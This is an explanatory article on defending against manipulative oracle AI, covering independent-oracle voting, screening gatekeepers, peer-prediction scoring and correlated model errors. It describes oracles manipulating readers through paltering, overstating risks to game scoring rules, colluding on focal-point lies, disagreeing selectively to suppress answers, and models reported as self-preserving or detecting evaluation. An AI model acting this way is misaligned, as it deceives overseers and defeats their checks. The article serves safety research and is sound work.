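# Procedural defenses against manipulation by oracle AI: independent oracles, gatekeepers and restricted readers

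## What an oracle AI is and how its answers can manipulate

An oracle AI is a system that can affect the world only by answering questions. It controls no machinery and has no network connection, and people decide what to do with its answers. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the oracle from the "genie", which carries out a command and then waits for the next, and the "sovereign", which pursues long-range aims on its own. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* notes that a pocket calculator is already a narrow oracle by this definition. The worry is about systems that know far more than the people who consult them.

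Locking such a system in a box provides some safety, but people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that even a perfectly isolated AI can affect the world through its answers, though in no other way.

The main academic treatment of oracle AI is *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a peer-reviewed article in *Minds and Machines* by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. They divided the safeguards into limits on the oracle's capability, attempts to shape its motivation, and checks and balances, in which people or other AI systems monitor it. Several of the measures examined below come from that article. All the measures below are procedural defenses, meaning rules about how people obtain, check, read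 and act on answers. These rules don't change the oracle's goals, so people can still use them when nobody is sure that the attempt to shape its motivation worked.

### The path of one answer

Suppose a finance ministry asks an oracle how likely a particular regional bank is to suffer a run before April. The oracle returns a probability and a page of reasons. A screener, here an analyst with no say over policy, reads the page and either passes it on or stops it. If the analyst passes it on, a deputy minister reads it, and the ministry then guarantees the deposits, forces a merger or leaves the bank alone.

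Each of the four procedures acts at a different point on this path. The ministry can put the question to several independent oracles, built or trained separately and kept from communicating, and compare their answers before anyone relies on them. It can have a gatekeeper, or a committee that votes under a stated rule, screen the answer before it reaches the deputy minister. It can limit who serves as deputy minister, how many answers that person sees and how long they stay in the role. It can also require a delay between reading an answer and acting on it.

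Anything on the page that could sway a deputy minister could also sway the analyst checking it, so screening moves the exposure to someone with less power but does not remove it. Distrust of a lone human guard goes back to 2002, when the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky twice played a boxed AI in private text chats of at least two hours, against gatekeepers who would collect $10 or $20 for keeping him in. According to *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016), he persuaded gatekeepers to let him out, and others later replicated the result. The players kept the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky called the evidence "strictly anecdotal". He left it to others to try the game with a committee of gatekeepers.

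### Manipulation and its neighbors

An oracle manipulates when it selects an answer for its effect on the reader's beliefs or actions rather than for its accuracy and usefulness. This happens whenever training, or a search over possible answers, favors an answer because of that effect, even if nothing like a human plot is involved.

Researchers have no agreed definition of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) traces the competing definitions to four concepts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation more narrowly than the definition above, as influence that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. It treats deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. The broader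 definition fits an oracle better, because a ministry has to decide whether to rely on a page before any harm shows and may never see the reasoning that produced it.

Some bad outcomes involve no manipulation. If the oracle puts the chance of a run at 5% because its data left out a batch of bad loans, it has made an honest error that better data would fix. If an official asks which depositors would panic first, receives an accurate list and bets against the bank's shares, the owner has misused the oracle. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) likewise excludes from its safety argument human misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A second oracle may well catch the missing loans, but none of the four procedures does much about a dishonest owner, because the owner runs them.

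Harder to place is the prediction that comes true because people read it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a worked case, in which a newspaper's AI publishes the probability *p* of a bank run and depositors react. The actual probability then becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the published forecast is 30%, the real chance falls to 24.6% because the forecast reassures people. If it is 70%, the real chance rises to 71.8%. Only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are still correct once people have read them. This effect is called performative prediction, and it can also make predictions self-defeating. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a fastest driving route that stops being the fastest once enough drivers take it on that advice.

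This kind of influence is not in itself manipulation. In a toy experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicts. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6, and the only prediction that comes true once published is 10.5. An oracle that reports 10.5 changes the company's profit, but it had no other accurate answer to give. In the bank example, an oracle bound to accuracy can still choose between 10% and 90%, and so between a bank that probably survives and one that probably fails. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, locates the danger in this choice. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced. Her question doesn't determine which of them the oracle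 gives, so whatever rule it uses to choose can affect her future. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of values fixed by a rule laid down in advance.

Manipulation proper doesn't require a single false sentence. Suppose the page on the bank opens with two late filings, a director's resignation and a fall in deposits, and mentions in its last line that the bank holds twice the capital the law requires. All of it is true, but the oracle chose that order because an alarmed deputy minister will refer more decisions to it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses the established word for this, paltering, which it describes as "literally true statements intended to mislead."

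Language models do something similar when given a goal. For *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favor of a decision and three against. They had 12 model configurations summarize the same six facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with an aim such as raising enrollment. The models hardly ever dropped the unwelcome facts, but all 12 configurations moved favorable facts forward and described the evidence in terms kinder to the institution's aim. Calling a maximum charge of $8,900 "just $8,900" would count as such a change in wording. A screener who only checked either summary's facts against the source would find little to object to.

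How much such presentation changes people's beliefs is less certain. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued for it. Their belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, but by only about 4.6 points when the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. An automated fact-checker still rated 5.9% of the model's claims in that condition as false, so false claims may explain some of the remaining effect. A system much better than GPT-4o at choosing among true statements might have a larger effect under the same requirement.

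### Three reasons an oracle might manipulate

In both experiments, people supplied the goal. An oracle that manipulates without being asked to must get its goal from somewhere else, and the literature describes three possible sources.

One reason an oracle's answers might manipulate is that the oracle has preferences about the world. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) disputed the assumption, often made by people who propose oracles, that a system which only answers questions needs no goals. He argued that picking a good answer out of all possible answers takes a powerful search, which involves choosing what to find out and how to think, and that such a search is dangerous when it is not guided by its users' values. Armstrong and O'Rourke model the worst case, in which the oracle gets its highest reward for escaping and at least one possible answer would eventually lead to its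 release, so the oracle gives that answer.

Bengio and colleagues dispute the premise. They treat predicting what agents will do, or what an action will lead to, as separate from choosing outputs to bring something about, and they propose training a system to do only the former. Training would fit a fixed body of data and would never reward the system for what happened after someone used its answers. Yudkowsky's point that answering well takes a great deal of search does not refute this, because searching for the best explanation of the data is different from searching for the answer with the best consequences. It is not yet known whether training can keep the two kinds of search separate in a very capable system. The proposal is also unfinished, because Bengio and colleagues state what the data-preparation step must achieve but have no completed algorithm for it.

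Manipulation can also come from training on human approval. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Bengio and colleagues observe that this rewards outputs for their effect on the evaluator. If evaluators like hearing that their bank is sound, training makes reassuring answers more likely, as well as accurate ones. The familiar result is sycophancy, or telling users what they would like to hear. This can happen without the system having any preference about banks or ministries, and the people it steers are usually pleased with the answers.

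The remaining motive can arise even in an oracle with no aim except a good score for accuracy. Forecasters often work under a proper scoring rule, a formula under which honest reporting earns the highest expected score. The guarantee assumes that the forecast does not influence the event. Take the newspaper's bank again and a standard rule, the quadratic score. If the AI publishes *p* and the run then has probability *f*, the expected score is

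2[pf + (1 − p)(1 − f)] − p² − (1 − p)².

Accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.82, so the rule gives the oracle no reason to favor the outcome in which the bank survives. If the oracle announces that a run is certain, the run follows with probability 94.6% and the expected score is 0.892, the highest available. An oracle that maximizes this score would therefore overstate the risk of a run and probably destroy the bank.

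The bank example reflects a general problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a forecast short of certainty that earns the best expected score almost never stays accurate after publication. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. The incentive is worst for questions about danger. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) remarks, people who ask an oracle about future risks hope for self-defeating predictions, while an oracle rewarded when its predictions come true has the opposite incentive. Armstrong and O'Rourke would score an oracle only on answers that nobody reads. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) would have predictors compete in a zero-sum game, an idea it tested only in a toy environment. Both proposals change the oracle's incentives, so neither is a procedural defense, though a ministry could combine either with procedural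 defenses.

### Today's language models and the two questions

A person who types a question into a chatbot, reads the reply and acts on it is using the chatbot as an oracle. The approval motive applies directly, since human feedback helped to shape the replies. However, many current models also browse the web, run code and send messages. A model with those tools is no longer an oracle, and a procedure that governs readers covers only the part of its influence that passes through a reader. An ordinary user also has no screener or enforced delay, and holds a conversation with the model instead of receiving a single answer. Babcock and colleagues had argued that people should not hold two-way conversations at all with an untrusted AI past some level of intelligence.

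Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies in which 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model used manipulative tactics when prompted to, and it changed what participants believed and did. How often it used these tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so a gatekeeper who counts suspicious phrases may misjudge how much an answer will influence its reader.

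It is less clear whether current models have preferences of their own. Bengio and colleagues suspect that training a system to imitate human writing also teaches it human drives, including self-preservation, and they point to mounting evidence of deceptive and self-preserving behavior. They also cite evidence that models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behavior in response. This last finding matters more for procedural defenses than the question of drives, because a procedure is a kind of test and the system may recognize it.

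The first question about any procedure is whether the oracle can predict it. A screening committee that stops crude manipulation may pass an answer designed to get past that committee, and a thirty-day wait offers little protection against an answer that takes effect in the sixth week. The second question is whether the safeguards fail together. Two checks that each miss one manipulation in ten will let through one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated, but one in ten if they miss the same ones. Separately trained oracles can also fail together. If two of them are scored by the quadratic rule on the bank in the newspaper example, and each expects depositors to read its own forecast, both will announce that a run is certain, even without communicating.

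## Asking several oracles the same question

The ministry could put its question about the bank to several oracles and rely on the answer only if they agree. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom explained why this might restrain an oracle that would otherwise lie. They borrowed an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 about how people coordinate when they cannot talk. Two strangers who need to meet in a city but have not arranged a place or time may both go to the main train station at noon, because each expects the other to think of it. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an answer that each party expects the others to choose when they cannot communicate.

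### The focal-point argument

The argument assumes that the oracles differ from one another. If they were all copies, each could predict the others' answers from its own inclination, and five copies would tell the same lie as easily as one. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) found in *More than Independent* that copies of one language model often make the same choice without communicating, and that mixtures of two models do so less.

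Each oracle also knows that the others exist. An oracle that thought it was alone would not expect to be contradicted, so comparing answers might catch its lie but would not deter it. But no oracle can know the details of how the others differ from it, because it could then work out which lie they would be likely to tell. Finally, the oracles cannot communicate, so they cannot agree on a lie beforehand. In practice, the owner must also prevent indirect contact, such as one oracle finding another's past answers in its data.

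Under these conditions a lie succeeds only if every other oracle tells the same one. Suppose the honest estimate of the probability of a bank run is 12%. An oracle that wants the ministry to relax could say 1%, 3% or 5%, but it cannot tell which of these the others would pick, or whether they also want the ministry to relax. They can all reach 12% from the evidence about the bank, without knowing anything about each other. The truth is therefore the strongest focal point, and an oracle that wants to match the others should report it.

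Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also had reservations. Answers that please the questioner are focal points too. If the ministry obviously hopes to hear that the bank is safe, every oracle can infer this from the question without knowing how the others work. This is a serious problem for systems trained on human approval, because their training pushes them all toward the pleasing answer before any of them predicts the others' answers.

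Two years later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a version in which the oracles have slightly different code and information. A simple mechanism compares their answers and shows them to people only if the answers all agree. He claimed only that this would "slightly mitigate" the danger. His version adds a useful protection because nobody reads a disputed answer, so a persuasive page from one dishonest oracle never reaches the deputy minister. Keeping the differences small helps honest oracles agree, but it also makes it easier for each oracle to predict the others' answers, and the focal-point argument depends on that being hard.

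### What to do when the oracles disagree

Withholding disputed answers lets an oracle choose which questions go unanswered, a weakness that the 2012 article had already identified. The oracle only has to give an answer that the others won't match. Suppose the ministry asks about ten banks, and one oracle aims to alarm it about the banking system. That oracle answers honestly about the four weak banks and gives odd figures for the six strong ones. The mechanism discards the disputed answers, so the ministry reads only four accurate reports of weak banks, selected by a single dishonest oracle.

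For this reason Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom preferred to treat disagreement as an alarm that stops the project. If two oracles give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is mistaken or lying, and the owner has good reason to find out which before asking anything else. Stopping the project prevents an oracle from suppressing one inconvenient answer and continuing to influence the rest, although an oracle could still end the project by disagreeing on purpose. The alarm can be combined with Bostrom's mechanism, which could hide the disputed texts from readers and report only that a dispute occurred.

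The alarm is practical only where honest oracles nearly always agree. Suppose two honest oracles each get 5% of yes/no questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 9.5% of questions, and the chance of getting through fifty questions without a disagreement is below 1%. An owner who has to shut everything down every week or two will soon start to ignore the alarm. Oracles that make the same mistakes will set it off less often, but only because they agree on some wrong answers. The size of this effect in real systems has to be measured.

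### A two-oracle game

Simple arithmetic shows how the owner's response to disagreement changes an oracle's incentive to lie. Two oracles answer the same question, and each tells either the truth or one particular lie. If both lie, each gains *g*, measured in whatever its training has led it to pursue. If their answers differ, someone loses *c*. If both tell the truth, no one gains or loses. Let *q* be the probability that one oracle assigns to the other lying.

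Suppose first that the owner can find out who lied and that only the liar pays. Lying then has an expected value of *qg* − (1 − *q*)*c*, and honesty is worth zero, so lying pays when

q > c / (g + c).

Now suppose the owner cannot tell who lied and penalizes both. The value of lying is unchanged, but an honest oracle now loses *c* whenever the other lies, so honesty is worth −*qc*. Lying pays when

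q > c / (g + 2c).

With *g* = 1 and *c* = 9, the threshold is 0.90 if only the liar is penalized and 0.47 if both oracles are. An oracle that thinks the other is equally likely to lie or tell the truth expects to lose 4 by lying under either rule. If only the liar is penalized, it loses nothing by being honest, so it tells the truth. If both are penalized, it expects to lose 4.5 by being honest, so it lies. Heavier penalties don't solve this, because *c*/(*g* + 2*c*) stays below one half no matter how large *c* is.

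Punishing every oracle for a disagreement therefore makes lying easier to sustain, and stopping the project does this if both oracles want it to continue. The alarm may still prevent harm from an answer already given, but the owner should then investigate, and the honest oracle should have reason to expect that the investigation will clear it.

Oracles could still coordinate on lying under either rule. Under both, an oracle does best by lying if it is certain that the other will lie, and by being honest if it is certain that the other will be honest, so both outcomes are equilibria. The focal-point argument is a reason to expect the honest equilibrium, but it does not rule out the dishonest one. Designers who want a stronger safeguard have proposed giving the oracles opposed rewards, so that one gains by exposing the other.

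The number of available lies also matters. Suppose the other oracle might tell the truth, with probability *t*, or any of several lies, and that a mismatch penalizes both oracles. A particular lie is then worth telling only if *q*/*t* exceeds *c*/(*g* + *c*), which is again 0.90 in the example. If the other oracle is honest 40% of the time and there is only one possible lie, the ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and lying is the better choice. If it divides the same 60% evenly among ten lies, the ratio for each is 0.06/0.4, or 0.15, and honesty is much better. By the focal-point argument, a lie that stands out from the other nine, such as the pleasing one, would take a larger share of the 60%, which raises its ratio and can make it worth telling again.

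Penalizing only the liar requires some independent access to the truth, though not for every question. Suppose the owner checks a random fraction *s* of answers, the oracles cannot tell which, and each is certain that the other will lie. If an unchecked lie gains *g*, a checked lie loses *c* and honesty carries no penalty, lying is no longer worthwhile once *s* exceeds *g*/(*g* + *c*), which is one question in ten with the numbers above. If the owner also penalizes both oracles for every unchecked disagreement, the required fraction rises to (*g* + *c*)/(*g* + 2*c*), or about 53%. Such random checks would remove the lying equilibrium, provided that they are reliable and that the questions can be checked. The bank's capital can be audited next week, but whether that one bank fails by April cannot show that a forecast of 12% was a lie.

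### Rewarding a report by comparing it with others

Economists have worked on the same problem for online reviews and student grading, where nobody knows the right answer and the organizer has only the reports. Their main tool is peer prediction, which rewards a report according to how well it helps predict someone else's report. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett analyzed its equilibria for questions with two possible answers.

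Rewarding oracles simply for agreeing with each other works poorly because an honest oracle may expect to be in the minority. Suppose two oracles judge many banks, and each finds 80% of them sound and 20% shaky. When one oracle finds a bank sound, the other does too 85% of the time. When one finds a bank shaky, the other still finds it sound 60% of the time. An oracle rewarded for matching the other would therefore call every bank sound, including the ones it considers shaky.

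Peer prediction turns each oracle's report into a forecast of the other oracle's report, then scores that forecast against what the other actually reports. If an oracle reports "sound", the mechanism forecasts an 85% chance that the other will also report "sound". If it reports "shaky", the mechanism lowers that chance to 60%. Under the quadratic rule from the newspaper example, the scores are as follows.

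| This oracle reports | Other reports "sound" | Other reports "shaky" |
|---|---|---|
| "sound" | 0.955 | −0.445 |
| "shaky" | 0.68 | 0.28 |

If the other oracle is honest, an oracle that finds a bank shaky expects a reward of 0.52 for saying so and 0.395 for calling it sound. If it finds the bank sound, it expects 0.745 for saying so and 0.62 for calling it shaky. Honesty is the best reply in both cases, even though an oracle that finds the bank shaky expects the other to contradict it.

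But suppose the other oracle calls every bank sound without looking. The best reply is then to do the same, which earns 0.955 every time, whereas two honest oracles would average only 0.70. Always saying "shaky" is also an equilibrium if both oracles do it, though it pays just 0.28. These equilibria are uninformative, because the reports no longer depend on the banks. They exist because the mechanism bases payments only on reports, so an oracle gains nothing by making its report informative if nobody else's is.

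Kong and colleagues showed that for two-answer questions the designer can usually repair this by choosing the scoring rule carefully and modifying the mechanism slightly, so that the honest equilibrium earns a higher reward than any other. The designer has to know how often the two answers occur and how closely the judgments are related. One answer also has to be more common than the other, because if both were equally common, two participants who reversed every answer would look exactly like two honest ones.

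*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) raises a more basic objection. Most of the repairs assume that each participant has a single piece of private information about each item. Students grading an essay have at least two: its quality, which takes effort to judge, and its length or formatting, which they see at a glance. If everyone grades by length, their reports vary from essay to essay and agree closely, so they look informative. The paper proves that no mechanism can guarantee that honest grading earns the highest reward if it uses only the reports and has no advance knowledge of how the judgments are distributed. For oracles, the answer that the questioner hopes to hear is a similar signal, because every oracle can detect it without effort.

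They recommend checking some of the answers. A teaching assistant grades a random sample, and students earn a reward for agreeing with the assistant on those and a flat payment for the rest. Honest grading is then each student's best choice whatever the others do, and the scheme needs fewer checks than combining the same teaching assistant with any of the peer-prediction mechanisms they examined. This agrees with the two-oracle game, in which a modest number of checks achieved more than penalties for disagreement.

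Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite several studies in which participants reported honestly under peer prediction and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. Kong and colleagues describe an experiment on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk in which participants were honest more often when paid a flat fee than when paid through peer prediction. They add that the task took little effort and that the experimenters told participants only the payoffs, not that honesty was an equilibrium.

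### Peer prediction with language models

Since 2025, researchers have tried these mechanisms on language models, mostly to train or rank them without an answer key. Peer prediction used only to rank finished answers is a procedural defense, like any other comparison of answers, but using it as a training reward goes further because it changes what the model learns to pursue.

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had one model answer questions while several others, built on different base models, judged each answer correct or incorrect. They were responding to an earlier design that rewarded a single judge for agreeing with the answerer, which gave it a reason to approve wrong answers. Their reward instead compares two judges over a batch of answers. It multiplies the number of answers both judged correct by the number both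 judged incorrect, then subtracts the product of the two counts of disagreement, one for each way the judges can split. A judge that approves everything gets zero, which removes the simplest equilibrium in which the judgments carry no information. The method raised accuracy on standard question sets by more than 10% over existing methods.

This design does not solve the essay-length problem. Suppose two honest judges assess ten answers. They agree that four are correct and four are incorrect, and each approves one answer that the other rejects. Their result is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1, or 15. If both instead approve the five longer answers and reject the five shorter ones, their result is 5 × 5 − 0 × 0, or 25. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy in a model where each judge has one private signal per answer, so their proof does not cover judges that can all see the same irrelevant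 feature, such as length.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) describes a different approach that handles whole written answers. A separate and possibly weak model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in log-probability. If its answer raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, it scores the natural logarithm of 2.5, about 0.92. The idea is that informed, honest answers help the expert predict what others will say, including their mistakes.

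In one experiment, four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was told to deceive, answered questions from 85 subjects. An expert model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the size, scored their answers. Training on the high-scoring and low-scoring answers restored most of the accuracy that a model had lost through earlier training to deceive. This worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to grade the answers directly.

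Their theorems, however, cover only a participant that deceives alone, not collusion. In experiments with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favored honest answers when one participant deceived and deceptive answers when two or three did. With a much smaller expert, the scores still favored honest answers when two deceived, but the results were mixed when three did. The deceivers were copies of one model instructed to deceive, and they did not coordinate. The scores are therefore least reliable in the case that matters most to an owner of several oracles, when most of them are dishonest in similar ways.

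The uninformative equilibrium has appeared in practice when researchers rewarded a single model for agreement among its own answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for matching the majority of their own answers. One general-purpose model improved on science questions at first, but after about 500 training steps it collapsed toward a single output that maximized agreement. Models with extra mathematical training improved under the same reward. In a small test in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a model trained with this type of reward on 64 multiple-choice questions mostly settled on the same letter for all of them.

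Rewarding agreement does not always lead to collapse. In the training runs of *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the model's majority answer on held-out problems changed from wrong to right about three times as often as repeated sampling alone would explain, though training on the true answers still gave better final accuracy. Agreement seems to work as a reward when a model already leans toward the right answers on most questions, but an owner worried about manipulation cannot assume that it does.

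*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) directly targets pleasing answers. It uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a form of peer prediction that rewards an answer for being more common than respondents predicted. Suppose every respondent predicts that 25% will call the bank shaky, and 40% do. Each "shaky" answer then scores the logarithm of 40/25, or 0.47, and each "sound" answer scores the logarithm of 60/75, or −0.22, even though "sound" is the majority view. A pleasing answer's popularity therefore adds nothing to its score if respondents predicted that popularity correctly. A further term rewards accurate predictions.

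Mytsyk and colleagues sampled groups of answers from one model to true/false questions in which a user pressed their own view. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. A simpler mechanism that likewise gives larger rewards for rarer answers had the same effect, while two mechanisms without this feature did not reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues only conjecture that the larger rewards are responsible, since they compared four mechanisms on one dataset. The answers also all came from a single model, so the reward draws out that model's existing beliefs, whether or not they are true.

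### Which questions allow a comparison

All of this assumes that someone can tell whether two answers match. This is easy for yes/no questions, but the focal-point argument is also weakest for them, because there is only one false answer and a liar doesn't have to guess which lie the others will tell.

A question with a numerical answer allows many possible lies, but the owner should set a tolerance in advance for how far apart two answers can be and still count as agreeing. If one oracle puts the bank's losses at 410 million and another at 420 million, the owner probably wants to count that as agreement. A wide tolerance lets an oracle skew its answer unnoticed. With a narrow one, honest oracles that want to avoid a mismatch may move from their best estimates toward round numbers that others are likely to choose.

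Forecasts also need a tolerance, and they are harder to compare when people will act on them. In the newspaper example, two honest oracles could answer 10% and 90%, since either forecast would be accurate once published. The question has more than one accurate answer, so if the disagreement set off an alarm, the owner would look for a lie when neither oracle had told one. The owner could avoid this by asking the oracles what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

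Plans and essays cannot be compared this way. One honest oracle may recommend a merger and another a deposit guarantee, and even if they choose the same plan, they will give different reasons in a different order. An alarm that treated these differences as disagreement would go off every time. As Qiu and colleagues note, majority voting works only where there are few possible answers, and with two participants any disagreement is a tie. Their own method can score long answers, but the correlation between its scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.02 in the humanities, and advice on whether to rescue a bank draws on both.

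A partial solution is to break a long answer into short questions. One oracle writes the plan, and the others say whether each claim in it is correct, much as the judges did for Chen and colleagues. This catches false claims, but it doesn't stop the first oracle from misleading readers through which claims it includes and where it puts them. For example, five oracles could confirm every line of the alarming but true page about the bank, even though the page mentions the bank's ample capital last.

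## How much agreement between AI systems proves

Agreement between separate oracles should reassure their owner only if the oracles tend to fail on different questions. Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which several people or teams independently write a program from one specification. The programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's output. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and says that people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs easier to write. Some early systems compared just two programs. Swedish State Railways used such a pair to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed, much like the alarm that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted for oracles.

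### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The case for N-version programming assumes that programs written separately fail independently. If so, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand should both fail on only one in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Students at two universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work and gave each student 15 worked examples for debugging. They accepted each program once it had passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and checked 241 outputs per case against those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million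 tests.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. One program from California failed on only 97 of the million cases, and one program from Virginia also failed on 94 of those. Fewer than one shared failure would be expected by chance.

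About half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment appeared in two or more programs. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing removes one-off mistakes and leaves the common ones. If testing does have this effect, thorough testing of oracles could make each one more accurate but leave them with much the same remaining errors.

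The experiment counted programs as failing together even when their wrong outputs differed, although comparing the outputs would have exposed those failures. It also covered only one application. After advocates of N-version programming criticized the work, Knight and Leveson described it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* as a test of one aspect of the technique, the statistical independence of failures. They had originally concluded that using several versions may still help, but by less than the assumption of independence implies.

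### False agreement between two oracles

The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate for two oracles. Consider only false claims, such as "this bank is sound" when the bank is failing. Let *p1* be the fraction of these claims that the first oracle accepts and *p2* the fraction that the second accepts. False agreement (*FA*) is the fraction that both accept.

If the errors are unrelated, *FA* is *p1* times *p2*. If the oracles tend to err on the same claims, *FA* is higher by the covariance of their errors, which is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations. An error either happens or does not, so its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This gives

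FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2)).

*FA* is also at most min(p1, p2), because two oracles cannot jointly accept more false claims than the more careful one accepts alone.

Suppose the first oracle accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%.

| Correlation of errors | False agreement | Share of the second oracle's errors that the first exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.5% | 90% |
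| 0.2 | 1.8% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 3.1% | 38% |
| 0.69 (full overlap) | 5% | 0% |

An owner who knows only each oracle's accuracy therefore cannot tell whether both will be wrong about 5 of every 1,000 false claims or 50. If the first oracle shares all of the second's errors, comparing their answers adds nothing to asking the second alone. Even then, the correlation between their errors is only 0.69, because the first oracle also makes errors that the second does not.

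### What nine votes are worth

A related formula covers larger panels. If *k* judges vote independently and each vote has variance *v*, the average of their votes has variance *v*/*k*. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance of the average rises to *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*. The effective number of votes is the size of the independent panel that would have this same variance:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

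Nine judges count as nine independent votes if they are uncorrelated, but as only one if they are perfectly correlated. For any correlation ρ above zero, a panel can't count as more than 1/ρ independent votes, however many judges the owner adds.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, a hundred models would be equivalent to 2.5.

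The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly raised the correlation, to 0.456.

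Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because the annotators often disagreed. But even where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine votes were worth only 2.67 independent votes. People do not judge independently either. Kohli estimated by the same measure that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

Voting still has some use, even though the panel compared poorly with its best member. An owner without an answer key does not know which model is best, and a vote protects against relying on a bad one. Voting gives much less protection against a mistake that most of the models share.

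### Better models make more similar mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on one leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. On the first, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably exceed the random rate, but agreement on a wrong answer is a problem for the owner whatever its cause.

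Kim and colleagues found that models shared more mistakes if they had the same developer or the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for both factors. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. An owner who buys oracles from different companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

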